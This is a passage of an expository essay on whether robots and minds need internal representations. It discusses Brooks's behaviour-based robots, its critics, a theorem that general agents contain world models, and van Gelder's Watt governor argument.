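At 1 metre the result is 1, so the robot moves closer. At half a metre it is −2, so the robot backs off. The two influences balance at about 0.71 metres, and the arrows on both sides point toward that distance, which makes it an attractor. Brooks describes the real robot sitting still in this situation, "defeated by the obstacle". It could stop slightly away from the balance point, because Avoid ignores very small forces. After a few seconds of idleness, Whenlook started a new search. A new goal changes the arrows, and the old attractor usually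 disappears.

One can also picture the arrows as slopes. Each obstacle is a hill whose height at distance d is 1/d, so its steepness falls as 1/d², and the robot always goes downhill. Brooks knew of this connection, noting that his sum of forces gives the direction of the minimum-energy path that Oussama Khatib had computed in work on controlling robot arms.

The field of arrows only approximates Allen's behaviour. The robot turned on the spot, rolled forward and ignored new steering commands until it had finished, so its track was a series of short straight lines. The arrows also leave out the modules' timers and internal states. A dynamicist could add these as further quantities, but the wiring diagram is probably easier to use for that part of the robot's behaviour. The field exists only in the drawing, since Allen computed only the arrow for its own position, using the latest echoes,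 and never compared it with the arrow anywhere else.

### What Brooks claimed

Brooks drew a general lesson from such robots in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, the subject of Jordanous's later history. The paper concludes that in very simple creatures, explicit representations and models of the world get in the way, and that it is better to use the world as its own model. It also offers a more daring hypothesis, that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building "the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems".

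When Brooks called the world its own model, he meant that a robot can look again instead of consulting a stored description. He argued in 1990 that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the trick is to sense it "appropriately and often enough". If somebody moves a chair, Allen's next echoes come from the chair's new position, and Allen has no stored fact to correct, as Shakey would have had. But a robot can look again only at what its sensors can reach, and they would not have reached Shakey's second route round the blocked door.

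Allen is good evidence that a robot can avoid things and wander without a central model. Brooks's hypothesis also assumes that most of intelligence is like this. He argued for that assumption from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving about and surviving in a changing world is the hard part, and that language and reasoning are "rather simple" once a creature can do that.

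Brooks himself raised an obvious objection, that symbols may have been the key invention, after which progress was fast. AI researchers could then skip the slow part and start with symbols. He replied that robots based on symbols had performed worse than his own. This was reasonable evidence about robots in 1990, but the tasks were different, since Allen never had to fetch anything. The time evolution took to reach a step is also an unreliable measure of its difficulty, because a long wait might mean only that nothing favoured the step earlier.

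Readers often took Brooks to be denying that his robots had any representations. Later in 1991, in a passage that Jordanous quotes, he called this criticism "invalid". He said a behaviour-based robot could contain "representations which are partial models of the world", and one of his group's later robots, Toto, built a map. He rejected the traditional schemes of symbolic AI and explicit representations of goals. Müller thinks Brooks was already backtracking on the title in the original paper, because he moves between denying representation and denying only central representation.

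### Numbers on a wire

Brooks nevertheless held that the messages inside a robot like Allen are not representations in the usual sense. He pointed out that the robot has no variables for a reasoning process to fill in and no rules to select by matching them against a description. Shakey's planner filled in variables and selected rules in this way when it planned to fetch the box. In Allen, one process passes a number to another, and an observer can interpret the number only by looking at what both processes do with it.

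This contrast with Shakey does not show that Allen has no representations. A word also gets its meaning partly from how people use it, so the need to look at sender and receiver to interpret a message may only show where the meaning comes from. Some messages in Allen also have more than one use. The sonar map goes both to Collide, which can stop the robot, and to Feelforce, which steers it. Feelforce's total goes to both Runaway and Avoid. Brooks himself wrote in 1990 that Allen had an "internal representation", in which every echo "represented a repulsive force".

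A one-metre reading from the left-hand sonar stands for the distance to whatever is there, and the robot steers by it. The reading can also be wrong, because a sound pulse may bounce off several walls before it returns. These features make it a representation by a lenient standard. It may fail a stricter one because it lasts about a second and can only affect how the robot moves away from what is in front of the sensor now. On that stricter view, it is more like the housefly's built-in estimate of where its target is.

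The running total in Integrate is a better candidate for a representation. It records how far and in what direction the robot has gone since it chose a goal, which Allen cannot work out from its current echoes. Pathplan uses the total to correct the robot's course. If a wheel slips, the total is wrong, and Allen stops in the wrong place as if it had arrived. In the simulation, Brooks gave every turn and forward movement a random error of up to 5 per cent, and the robot missed its goals slightly. The total meets all three conditions for a representation, so Allen contains at least one, though a very limited one, despite having no central model. The first two layers work without it.

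Kirsh observed that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose messages vary with features of the surroundings, and that if this is enough for representation, then Brooks accepts representation too. But the robots lack concepts. A creature with the concept of red can recognise that an apple and some paint are both red, and can consider whether something it has not seen might be red. Allen has readings that vary with nearness, but it cannot apply the concept of nearness to an object in another room, or compare how things are with how they might have been.

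### Allen as a symbol system

Alonso Vera, a psychologist, and Herbert Simon, who co-proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, went much further than Kirsh. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) called Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". They define a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that denotes something, such as an object, a pattern of stimulation or a movement. It need not be a word, and nobody has to be conscious of it. They argued that Brooks's robots turn sensory information into symbols and process these to produce further symbols that denote motor actions. On this account, even a hardwired link between a stimulus and a response involves denotation.

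They also denied that relying on the world instead of on memory is special to the new robotics. Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a pile of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One program works from a stored list of goals and never checks the pegs, so it cannot recover if somebody moves a disk. Another stores no list of goals. Before each move it checks the pegs and finds the largest disk that is not yet in place. If a smaller disk is in the way, it makes moving that disk its first goal. Because it checks the pegs each time, it recovers at once from interference. Both programs are symbolic, so a symbolic system can also rely on the world instead of a stored model.

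That argument succeeds against anyone who thinks symbols make a system slow to respond to change. It is less successful as a description of Allen, because Vera and Simon define symbols so broadly that they also count the information in DNA as symbolic. If genes and sonar readings both qualify, calling Allen a symbol system no longer implies that it resembles Shakey in any interesting way. In a reply also called *Situated Action*, William Clancey (1993) rejected the underlying assumption that structures in the nervous system are similar in kind to the symbols people create, and described it as a category error.

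Vera and Simon had a stronger argument about more demanding behaviour. If someone carries a chimpanzee to hidden food by a roundabout route, the animal can later go straight back to the food. They thought this required a more lasting representation than an ant needs, one that the animal can use to work out something new. Allen's Integrate and Pathplan modules do a little of this when they find the direct line to a goal after a detour. They are the only part of Allen that solves this sort of problem, and the part that most clearly contains a representation.

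### No one in charge

Müller thinks both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. He goes through the features Brooks claimed for his approach and finds that several apply to any robot. Shakey, for instance, had a body and acted in real surroundings. Müller also thinks a classical program's symbols mean nothing to the machine, so he concludes that Brooks's robots have as much or as little representation as classical AI. The remaining difference is that Brooks removed central control.

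Allen's wiring supports the claim about control. No module receives all the information or makes all the decisions. Pathplan can send a desired direction, but Avoid may change it and Collide may stop the robot, and Pathplan receives feedback only from the movement of the wheels. Without Pathplan, Allen still wanders about without hitting things, whereas Shakey without its planner and model can do little more than stop when a whisker touches something.

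The part about representation is less convincing. Shakey's statement that a box is in the next room could guide the robot while the box was out of sight, and several programs could use the statement for different purposes. Most of Allen's messages could not be used in either way. The machines therefore differed in what they could do, whatever the labels mean to a programmer. This difference is also connected with central control, because a fact that many processes can use has to be stored where they can all access it. By doing without a shared store, Brooks also gave up most of the uses that make a state resemble a belief.

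### Whether Allen has goals or beliefs

In the 1991 paper, Brooks described a robot of this kind as a collection of competing behaviours. He wrote that any coherent pattern in what it does emerges in the eye of an observer. Someone who watches Allen go round a person to the far corner will naturally talk about what it wants and knows, but nothing inside Allen has to match that description.

The description could still be true. An observer who thinks that Allen is trying to reach the corner can predict that it will return to its course after a detour, and will usually be right. This pattern depends on the robot and the room, not on the observer. If having a goal only means behaving this way, Allen has goals without needing to store them. If a goal has to be an inner state that guides behaviour, the answer depends on the layer. No module in the lowest layer contains the aim of avoiding collisions,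 which was Brooks's own aim and which he built into the way the modules push and halt the robot. In the third layer, however, the Pathplan module holds an angle and a distance and steers by them until the robot is close enough to its destination. This is an explicit goal in the ordinary engineering sense, although Brooks later said he rejected explicit goals.

On Vera and Simon's reading, it is easy to credit Allen with simple goals and beliefs, since its internal patterns denote things and lead to suitable actions. On Müller's reading, the angle and distance in Pathplan mean something to Brooks but nothing to Allen, so neither Allen nor Shakey has goals or beliefs of its own. A functionalist can take a middle position. The total in Integrate has a small part of the role of a belief about where the robot is, because it comes from the robot's movements, combines with a goal and affects what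 the robot does next. But Allen cannot check the total against a landmark, as Shakey could check its recorded position, or draw any other conclusion from it.

Brooks also wrote that Allen would "happily sit" in the middle of a room, and that with the second layer running it was "no longer content" to do so. The wiring gives no reason to take these words literally. Allen sat still because the total push was below Runaway's threshold, and it moved off because a timer had produced a new heading.

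## Genghis, Herbert and Toto: how far the layered approach went

After Allen, which never handled an object or returned to a place it had left, Brooks's group built robots with harder jobs. Genghis coordinated six legs, Herbert collected empty drink cans from people's desks, and Toto travelled to places beyond the range of its sensors. Toto did this with a map, so it is the best test of what Brooks's attack on representation means.

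### Genghis: walking from leg reflexes

Genghis was 35 centimetres long and weighed about a kilogram. Each of its six rigid legs had one motor to swing it forward and back and another to raise and lower it. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes a controller that Brooks built in eight stages by adding finite state machines, as he had with Allen. Brooks states the total number of machines for simple walking and for the complete network, and the other totals come from adding up the machines he describes.

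| Stage | Machines added | Total | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up | 12 | 12 | Holds its legs in a standing position |
| Simple walking | 20 | 32 | Walks, but takes no account of the ground |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | Eases off when a leg presses too hard on something |
| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | Lifts a leg higher if it met resistance on the last step |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Lifts a front leg higher when a whisker touches an obstacle |
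| Pitch stabilisation | 2 | 54 | Sags less when its body tilts steeply |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Walks only when something warm moves nearby |
| Steered prowling | 1 | 57 | Follows a slowly walking person |

Most of the walking comes from reflexes. When a trigger message makes a leg lift, another machine detects that the leg is up and swings it forward, and a third then pulls it down. Meanwhile, a single balancing machine adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and nudges the legs until the total is zero. If all six start at zero and one lifted leg swings 25 degrees forward, the balancing machine moves the other five back to −5 degrees each. Their feet are on the ground, so this pushes the body forward. The lifted leg's own reflex suppresses the backward nudges to that leg.

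The last machine needed for walking triggers the legs. If it triggers a different leg every 0.4 seconds, the robot walks in a ripple from back to front. If it triggers three legs at once every 1.2 seconds, the robot walks on alternating tripods, as many insects do. To change the gait, Brooks only had to replace this one machine.

No part of Genghis keeps a record of where the whole body is or plans the path of a foot. But the order in which the legs move does come from one place. Brooks calls the networks "completely decentralized" in his summary and, more accurately, claims "very limited central coordination" in his conclusion. (Randall Beer's simulated walker, whose controller evolved, has no hand-written sequence of this kind.)

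The later stages show both the appeal and the drawbacks of the layered method. In tests on a flat surface with one obstacle five centimetres high, force balancing reduced the variation in the robot's forward and backward tilt by about a third. But when the body tilted steeply, the legs at the lower end carried most of the weight, so the reflex lifted them and the robot sagged further. Brooks added two machines to block the reflex during a steep tilt, which reduced the variation to a little over half its original value.

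A designer has to find conflicts between behaviours by watching the robot, and adding behaviours makes more conflicts possible. Genghis is less complex than its 57 finite state machines suggest, because 48 of them are six copies of the same eight designs. In 1990 Brooks listed getting more than about a dozen behaviour-producing modules to work together as one of the problems still to be solved.

The final stage makes Genghis appear to want something. When six infrared sensors detect a moving person, the steering machine shortens the backward stroke of the legs on that side, so the robot turns that way. The machine must repeat its message at every step because the legs return to their normal stroke each time. If the person leaves the sensors' field of view, about 45 degrees wide, Genghis keeps no record of the person and soon stops. It has less of a goal than Allen had in its third layer,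 where one module stored an angle and a distance.

### Herbert: one behaviour sets off the next

Jonathan Connell programmed Herbert to go into people's offices and take empty soda cans from their desks. His thesis, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989), describes more than 40 independent processes running on 24 small processors. According to Brooks, the modules that produced Herbert's behaviour sent each other no messages. Each took its input from sensors, and a separate network settled conflicts between their commands to the motors.

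A successful run went roughly as follows. Herbert followed the walls into an office, using 30 infrared sensors to avoid obstacles. A laser scanned up to about 12 feet ahead and produced a depth image once a second. When a can-like shape appeared in the image, the can-finding process drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can, and the wheels stopped.

The processes that controlled Herbert's arm monitored the wheels and began to move the arm when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal from the can finder that there was a can to pick up. Sensors on the hand then located the can, and the arm moved the hand until the can was between the fingers, where it broke an infrared beam and made the hand close. Once the hand had closed on something, the arm drew back, and Herbert took the can home using a compass and its proximity sensors.

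Each of Herbert's actions changed something physical, and another process sensed that change and took over, so Herbert needed no stored sequence of steps or expectation of what would happen next. If a person put a can between its fingers, the hand closed and the arm drew back, just as if Herbert had found the can itself. A planner still on the step "find a can" would need some way of detecting that it could skip ahead, which Shakey's executive program had.

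The arrangement relies on each event meaning what it usually means in an office. Stationary wheels normally meant that a can was in front of the robot, because Connell had designed the can finder to stop it there. The hand would close on anything between its fingers, including a pen. Brooks reports that the arm coped with many different cluttered desktops, but he gives no success rate. His account is good evidence that a robot can carry out a fairly long sequence of useful actions without an internal plan, but weak evidence about how dependable such a robot can be.

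When Herbert reached for a can on a desk, the reaching did not depend on any internal state about the can. One process responded to the can's shape, but its output only steered the wheels. The arm responded to the wheels, and the hand responded to the broken beam. An observer would say that Herbert reached out because it believed there was a can on the desk, but it is hard to find even a minimal belief here unless one attributes it to the whole pattern of behaviour.

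### Toto: a map made of behaviours

Unlike Herbert, which could act only on what it was sensing at the time, Toto could go to a landmark at the other end of an office. Maja Mataric describes Toto's three layers in *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation*. The lowest is a set of reflexes that make the robot trace the edges of walls and furniture. The next recognises landmarks from the robot's movement and from its twelve sonars and compass. For example, it classifies a long straight run with something close on both sides as a corridor. The third builds a map.

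Toto's map is a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Each node is a small behaviour made of finite state machines, and all the nodes start out identical and unassigned. When Toto detects a new landmark, an unused node comes to represent it and is linked to the node for the previous landmark. When Toto detects that landmark again, the matching node becomes active, and the active node records Toto's location. All the nodes compare themselves with the current landmark at the same time, so locating the robot takes no longer on a large map than on a small one.

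A person chose a destination by pressing a button on the robot. The node for that destination then sent activation to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs. Suppose, with invented distances, that Toto is in corridor A and is heading for wall G. One route goes 4 metres to a cluttered area, B, and 5 more to G. The other goes 2 metres to wall C, 2 more to corridor D, and a final 3 to G. Each node adds the length of the link as it passes the activation on. Two signals arrive at A, one through B with a total of 9 metres and one through C with a total of 7, so Toto sets off for C. If the nodes counted links instead of metres, Toto would go through B, because that route has fewer links. Mataric's method can compute either kind of shortest path.

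The activation keeps spreading while the robot moves, so Toto never stores the complete route. At C it again goes toward the neighbour with the smallest total. If the way from D to G is blocked, Toto detects that it cannot get through, changes the map and goes round by B. Shakey did something similar when it found a box in front of a door. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports that Mataric tested Toto in a cluttered office for two months, in more than 40 trials.

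Toto's map is a representation by any reasonable standard. The link between D and G stands for a passage, the robot uses it while the passage is out of sensor range, and the link is wrong if a cupboard now blocks the way. The link is also closer to a belief than anything in Allen, because it came from perception, combines with different goals to produce different movements, and is removed when the evidence contradicts it.

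Two claims from the case against representation still stand after Toto. The first is Brooks's proposal that representation is the wrong unit for building the bulkiest parts of an intelligent system. Toto's two lower layers work without the map, and they handle most of the robot's moment-to-moment movement. The second is that a map need not be a passive store of facts for a planner to read. Mataric (1992), in *Integration of representation into goal-driven behavior-based robots*, writes that the design "removes the distinction between the control program and the map". Shakey's planner read a list of facts that did nothing by themselves, whereas Toto has no planner to read its map because the nodes produce the route themselves. Brooks made the point more generally in a paper on behaviour-based systems, where he argued that they have no separate modules for planning or learning, but that an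 observer can see both happening in the system as a whole.

This difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because a conventional program could store the same landmarks and distances in a table, do the same additions and send the robot the same way. Vera and Simon, who counted even Allen's messages as symbols, could easily count Toto's nodes too. The more important difference is that Toto's map, like Allen's messages, has fewer uses than Shakey's list of facts. Its nodes can recognise a landmark and pass on activation. The map holds the information needed to tell whether two corridors are the same length, but no part of Toto could compare them until a designer added a part to do so. Other groups kept a separate planner above reactive processes, in what roboticists call three-layer hybrid architectures.

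### What the surroundings cannot tell a robot

David Kirsh had finished his reply to Brooks by early 1988, before Toto existed. He explained well why so much skilled behaviour needs no concepts. A jigsaw puzzle has many possible moves, but a piece either fits a gap or does not, and a correct piece never has to come out. A player who looks at the right features can finish the puzzle without thinking ahead. Kirsh called such activity situation-determined. He argued that it is possible only where the surroundings offer enough cues and a move that looks good now will not lead to a trap.

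He listed five kinds of activity that go beyond this:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- responding to things out of sensory range, such as a future danger
- taking an objective view of a situation, as one does in following a recipe or somebody's advice
- solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper it will take to wrap a parcel
- creative activity that no stimulus prompts, including much of language

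Tasks often combine simple skills with decisions that depend on things out of sight. The immediate situation may determine how to pour tea, but the number of cups to put on the tray depends on people in another room.

Kirsh also argued that a robot with many desires would need to represent them. A simple robot could choose as a hungry person does in front of an open refrigerator, picking from what is there according to its strongest need. This doesn't explain how someone can turn down an unpleasant breakfast for the sake of a good lunch, which requires weighing a present option against an absent one, and taste against hunger. Kirsh concluded that without some way of managing desires, such robots "will be little more than insects or lower animals". On this view, Genghis and Herbert have at most a set of needs that control their behavior one at a time.

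Brooks answered objections of this type in 1990, under the heading "But It Can't Do X". He wrote that nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. He asked for the same freedom to work step by step that symbolic AI had enjoyed. That is a reasonable request for time, but it does not answer Kirsh, who had given reasons to think that the missing abilities need something of a different kind.

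Toto is a better answer, at least for the second item on Kirsh's list. It responds to places outside its sensory range, which Mataric achieved by adding behaviours to a layered robot. Work at Northwestern University on *tagged behavior based systems* goes further. It starts from the observation that a robot's many processes each keep their own limited representation of the world, and that constantly synchronising these with a central database is probably unrealistic. The proposed alternative is meant to remove the need for such a database while keeping much of the capability of classical AI systems. Both replies accept that a robot needs representation but maintain that it can do without a central store.

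In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that opponents of representation had chosen examples in which the thing that matters is present and easy to detect throughout. They called other tasks "representation-hungry", because the relevant thing is either absent (elsewhere, in the future or merely possible) or present but too abstract for any simple physical feature to reveal it. A thief who wants the valuables in a house, for example, has to pick out a painting, a stamp and a signed letter, which share no shape or colour.

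The three robots fit this account well. Genghis and Herbert responded to things in front of them and needed no lasting representation. Toto had to deal with absent places, and Mataric gave it a lasting representation in the form of a map. But one designer's use of a map does not prove that every solution needs one. A robot could leave marks on the floor and follow them back, as Kirsh noted people do when they blaze a trail. The marks would serve as its memory, and the robot would only have to respond to what it could sense. Kirsh answered that many places do not allow this. Marks also help only with places the robot has already visited, and they do not help with the case of the thief.

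Hubert Dreyfus returned to the subject in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007). He called Brooks's approach, which did without lists of facts, an important advance. But he judged that the robots responded only to a few fixed features their designers had selected, and not to a context in which the importance of things can change. They therefore avoided the frame problem without solving it. Nothing irrelevant could distract Herbert, because Connell had decided in advance what its sensors would respond to.

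Kirsh and Dreyfus agreed that the robots would not scale up as they were, but for different reasons. Kirsh thought they lacked concepts, while Dreyfus thought that adding representations would bring back the old problem of deciding which ones matter. Dreyfus looked for a solution in models of the brain as a dynamical system. Toto gives some support to his criticism, since it could learn new landmarks but not new kinds of landmark. Brooks could reply that insects also have fixed sensitivities, and that he had always presented the abilities people share with other animals as a starting point for understanding higher thought.

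### Vacuum cleaners and agents without sight

Commercial robots later went through a similar change. Brooks founded iRobot in 1990 with Colin Angle, who had built most of Genghis's electronics, and Helen Greiner. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner, launched in 2002, had no map. It moved in spirals, followed walls and changed direction when it bumped into something, and given enough time it covered most of a floor. In 2015 the company added a camera and software that built a map during cleaning. A model released in 2018 kept its map between runs, so the owner could send it to a particular room.

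The early Roomba shows that a robot can do a useful job in millions of homes by reacting to what it touches. Later models also use a map, which lets them spend less time on floor that is already clean and obey instructions about a room they are not in. Such instructions concern something absent, which is where Clark and Toribio's account predicts a map would help. These models kept the reflexes for bumps and stairs, so they are closer to Toto than to Shakey.

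Engineers chose to put the map into the Roomba, but Erik Wijmans and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, found that neural networks had formed a map without being designed to. They trained the networks to reach a given point in simulated homes. The agents had no vision and sensed only their own movement, but they had a memory that carried over from step to step. They reached the target about 95 per cent of the time in unfamiliar homes, largely by following walls.

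Wijmans and colleagues then trained a second network to reconstruct a floor plan from an agent's memory, and it could do so for the areas the agent had passed through. This alone would show only that the memory contained the information, not that an agent used it. So they also gave the memory from the end of one journey to a new agent starting the same journey. The new agent took shortcuts and avoided the first one's detours, which means that it used the information to find its way. The result is strong evidence that a map can be useful even when training rewards only arrival, though it does not show that every successful navigator must have one.

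### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to prove a claim of that stronger kind. They present it as an answer to Brooks, who they say held that all intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations of the world. A world model is an inner structure that a system can use to predict what will happen, including after actions it has not taken. For the theorem, they define it more exactly as a set of estimates, accurate to within some limit, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

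The theorem assumes that the agent's surroundings have a finite number of states and that the agent always knows their current state. The probabilities never change, at least two actions are available, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also accept goals from outside and choose its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If δ is 0.2, it must succeed at least 80 per cent as often.

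The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door sticks, and a push opens it seven times in ten. An experimenter who does not know this figure gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then get through the door at most six times in ten separate attempts, or it can turn right first and then get through more than six times. The agent cannot change how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the likelier alternative. The chance of more than six successes is 65 per cent, so a perfect agent turns right.

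The experimenter now raises the threshold from six to seven. The chance of more than seven successes is only 38 per cent, so the agent turns left. From the point at which it switches, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, without watching a single push. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but it cannot be far out without breaking the condition on its success. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the experimenter can recover the whole set of probabilities. If p is the true probability, the error is at most

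√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten attempts at the door make a goal of depth 21, and for a perfect agent the error is at most about 0.14. With a hundred attempts, that limit falls to about 0.05, or about 0.06 if the agent is only half as successful as the best possible one. So an agent that handles long enough goals must carry accurate information about its surroundings, even if it often fails.

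Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a small random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.17 for agents with little experience and short goals to 0.03 for those with the most experience and long goals. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem does not allow. But these agents were built to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model, but gives no evidence that a model forms in an agent designed without one.

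A second theorem covers agents whose goal must come about directly after their first action. No procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent, even a perfect one. The agent does not need a world model, because to choose well it only has to know which action is most likely to work. For example, it should turn left rather than right whether the chances of success are 90 and 80 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent.

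This exception covers much of what Brooks's robots did well. Genghis's leg reflexes and Herbert's grasp each produce a suitable action now, and neither depends on the odds of later success. The theorem also does not apply to an agent with a single long task, because its condition concerns many different goals. The first Roomba could clean a whole floor without a map because that was its only task. Toto could take any known landmark as its goal, and it had a map, as the theorem would lead one to expect, although a real office does not meet the theorem's assumptions.

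The theorem rules out an agent that handles a wide range of long goals without information about how its surroundings work. This counts against the boldest version of Brooks's position but not against the version he defended later in 1991, which allowed partial models, because the proof puts no conditions on where the information is or what form it takes. The information could be spread across Toto's nodes, listed in Shakey's logic, or held in a table that gives the right first move for each of the experimenter's bets.

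For the same reason, one should be careful about calling the result a proof of inner representation. Richens and colleagues say it shows that a model exists in the agent's pattern of choices, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the settings that AI agents work in, goes further and cites the theorem as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. But according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers now apply the term "world model" to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict the results of actions. The theorem does not show that an agent needs any of these as a separate component.

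*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. It allows agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, a perfect agent makes one informed choice, between the two alternatives in the bet, and then moves at random until it happens to do what the goal requires, possibly without ever detecting that it has succeeded.

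Cifuentes calls this result "somewhat counterintuitive" and points out that it depends on the goals referring to the real states of the world and on the agent having unlimited time. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the underlying world, and the theorem might also fail if the agent were penalized for slowness. An agent of this kind has the odds right and can act on them, but it could not tell whether the door in front of it was open. Toto's map is much cruder, but Toto does use it to keep track of where it is.

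## The Watt governor: an argument that cognition need not be computation

Brooks's robots had no central model, or an unusual one, but they all ran on programs. Tim van Gelder made the more radical argument that a system can do a job that seems to require calculation without calculating anything, and that the mind may be such a system. He argued this most fully in a 1995 essay, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* His main example was the governor that James Watt added to the steam engine in the late eighteenth century.

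### Two ways to steady an engine

A steam engine in a cotton mill turned a flywheel, which drove the looms. The looms needed a steady speed, but the flywheel slowed when more looms were running and sped up when the fire burned hotter. Something had to keep adjusting the throttle valve, which controls how much steam enters the engine.

Van Gelder first describes a device that would do this by computation. It would repeat these steps:

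1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed, and return to step 1 if the two are the same.
3. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate the valve adjustment that would produce that change.
4. Adjust the valve and return to step 1.

This imagined governor has four features that van Gelder thinks usually come together. It contains representations, such as a number for the speed. It computes by deriving further numbers from that one. It repeats a sequence of steps. It is also "homuncular", meaning that separate parts do separate subtasks and pass on the results, as if each part contained a little man with his own job.

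Watt's governor, which he adapted from windmills, works differently. The flywheel turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle and swing outward and upward as it turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve. If the engine speeds up, the arms rise and partly close the valve, which lets in less steam and slows the engine. If the engine slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens. No part of the device calculates how far the valve should move.

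Many modern engines have electronic governors that work roughly like the computational one van Gelder imagines. Both this design and Watt's can keep an engine's speed steady, so one cannot tell from the steady speed which kind of governor an engine has.

### The equation for the arms

Van Gelder describes the movement of the arms with a differential equation:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

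Here θ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, and θ″ is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and n is a constant for the gearing, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The remaining symbols are g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), l, the length of an arm, and r, a constant for the friction at the hinges. The term with nω is the outward effect of the spinning, the term with g is gravity pulling the arms down, and the term with r is friction, which opposes movement in either direction.

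When the arms are at rest, θ′ and θ″ are both zero and the friction term vanishes. If the arms are not hanging straight down, the other two terms must balance, which happens when

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

Suppose the arms are half a metre long. At a spindle speed of 5 radians per second, or about 48 turns a minute, the right-hand side is 9.81 / (0.5 × 25) = 0.785, and the arms settle at about 38 degrees. At 6 radians per second they settle at about 57 degrees. Below about 4.4 radians per second the right-hand side is greater than 1, which no cosine can be, so the arms hang straight down. This speed is a bifurcation. Hanging down is an attractor below it, but above it the slightest disturbance sends the arms up to a new attractor.

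The equation also describes how the arms move from one resting angle to another. Suppose the arms have settled at 38 degrees and the spindle suddenly speeds up from 5 to 6 radians per second and stays there. The outward term is now larger than the gravity term, and the arms begin to rise with an acceleration of about 5.4 radians per second per second. Even without friction, they would need nearly 0.4 seconds to reach the new resting angle of 57 degrees, and they would then overshoot it and keep swinging, because they need friction to settle.

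### From the engine to the mind

Van Gelder's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Keeping an engine at a steady speed looks like a task that requires measurement and calculation.
2. Watt's governor does it with neither, relying instead on the coupling between arm angle and engine speed.
3. So even if one can describe a task as a calculation, whatever performs the task may not be calculating.
4. A main reason for thinking that cognition is computation is that nobody could see how else cognitive tasks might get done.
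5. The governor shows how else. Cognition may be the movement of coupled quantities through a state space.

The fourth step is aimed at arguments like that of Newell and Simon, who had counted the lack of a precise rival as support for their hypothesis. Van Gelder concluded only that the dynamical view was a real and currently viable alternative. He did not claim that the governor thinks, or that he had shown people to be like it.

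If the governor really doesn't compute, the argument shows that cognition without computation is possible. It gives much less reason to think that human cognition works this way. The governor's task suits it unusually well, because the engine speed it has to control is always acting on it. It could not prepare for the added load of extra looms that will start at noon. Planning for noon is "representation-hungry" in Clark and Toribio's sense, because it depends on something that isn't yet present, and nothing in the governor's design suggests how coupling alone could manage it.

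### Whether the arms represent the speed

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answered each of his reasons.

Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the notion seems to add nothing. Bechtel replied that these explanations rely on the idea without using the word. A flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to convert the speed into the position of a lever, which can. Anyone explaining the device to someone who did not understand it would begin by pointing out that the arms register the speed.

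Van Gelder also argued that a mere correlation between angle and speed would not make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agreed, but said that what correlation lacks is a user, and that the governor has one because its valve mechanism uses the angle.

According to van Gelder, the arm angle does not even correlate properly with the engine's speed, because the arms lag behind the engine. In the example above, just after the spindle speeds up from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms are still at 38 degrees, the resting angle for the old speed. The same angle goes with different speeds at different moments, and the valve responds to the angle throughout. Bechtel did not think this mattered, because a representation can be late or wrong. He argued, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, that an instrument built to detect radiation leaks would still represent leaks even if every alarm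 it gave was false.

Van Gelder considered the coupling itself the deepest reason. Angle and speed are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior", and he thought that standing for something was too simple a relation to capture this. Bechtel answered that a state can stand for something by being coupled to it. A speedometer needle, for example, shows a car's speed even though it also affects that speed by influencing how the driver uses the pedals.

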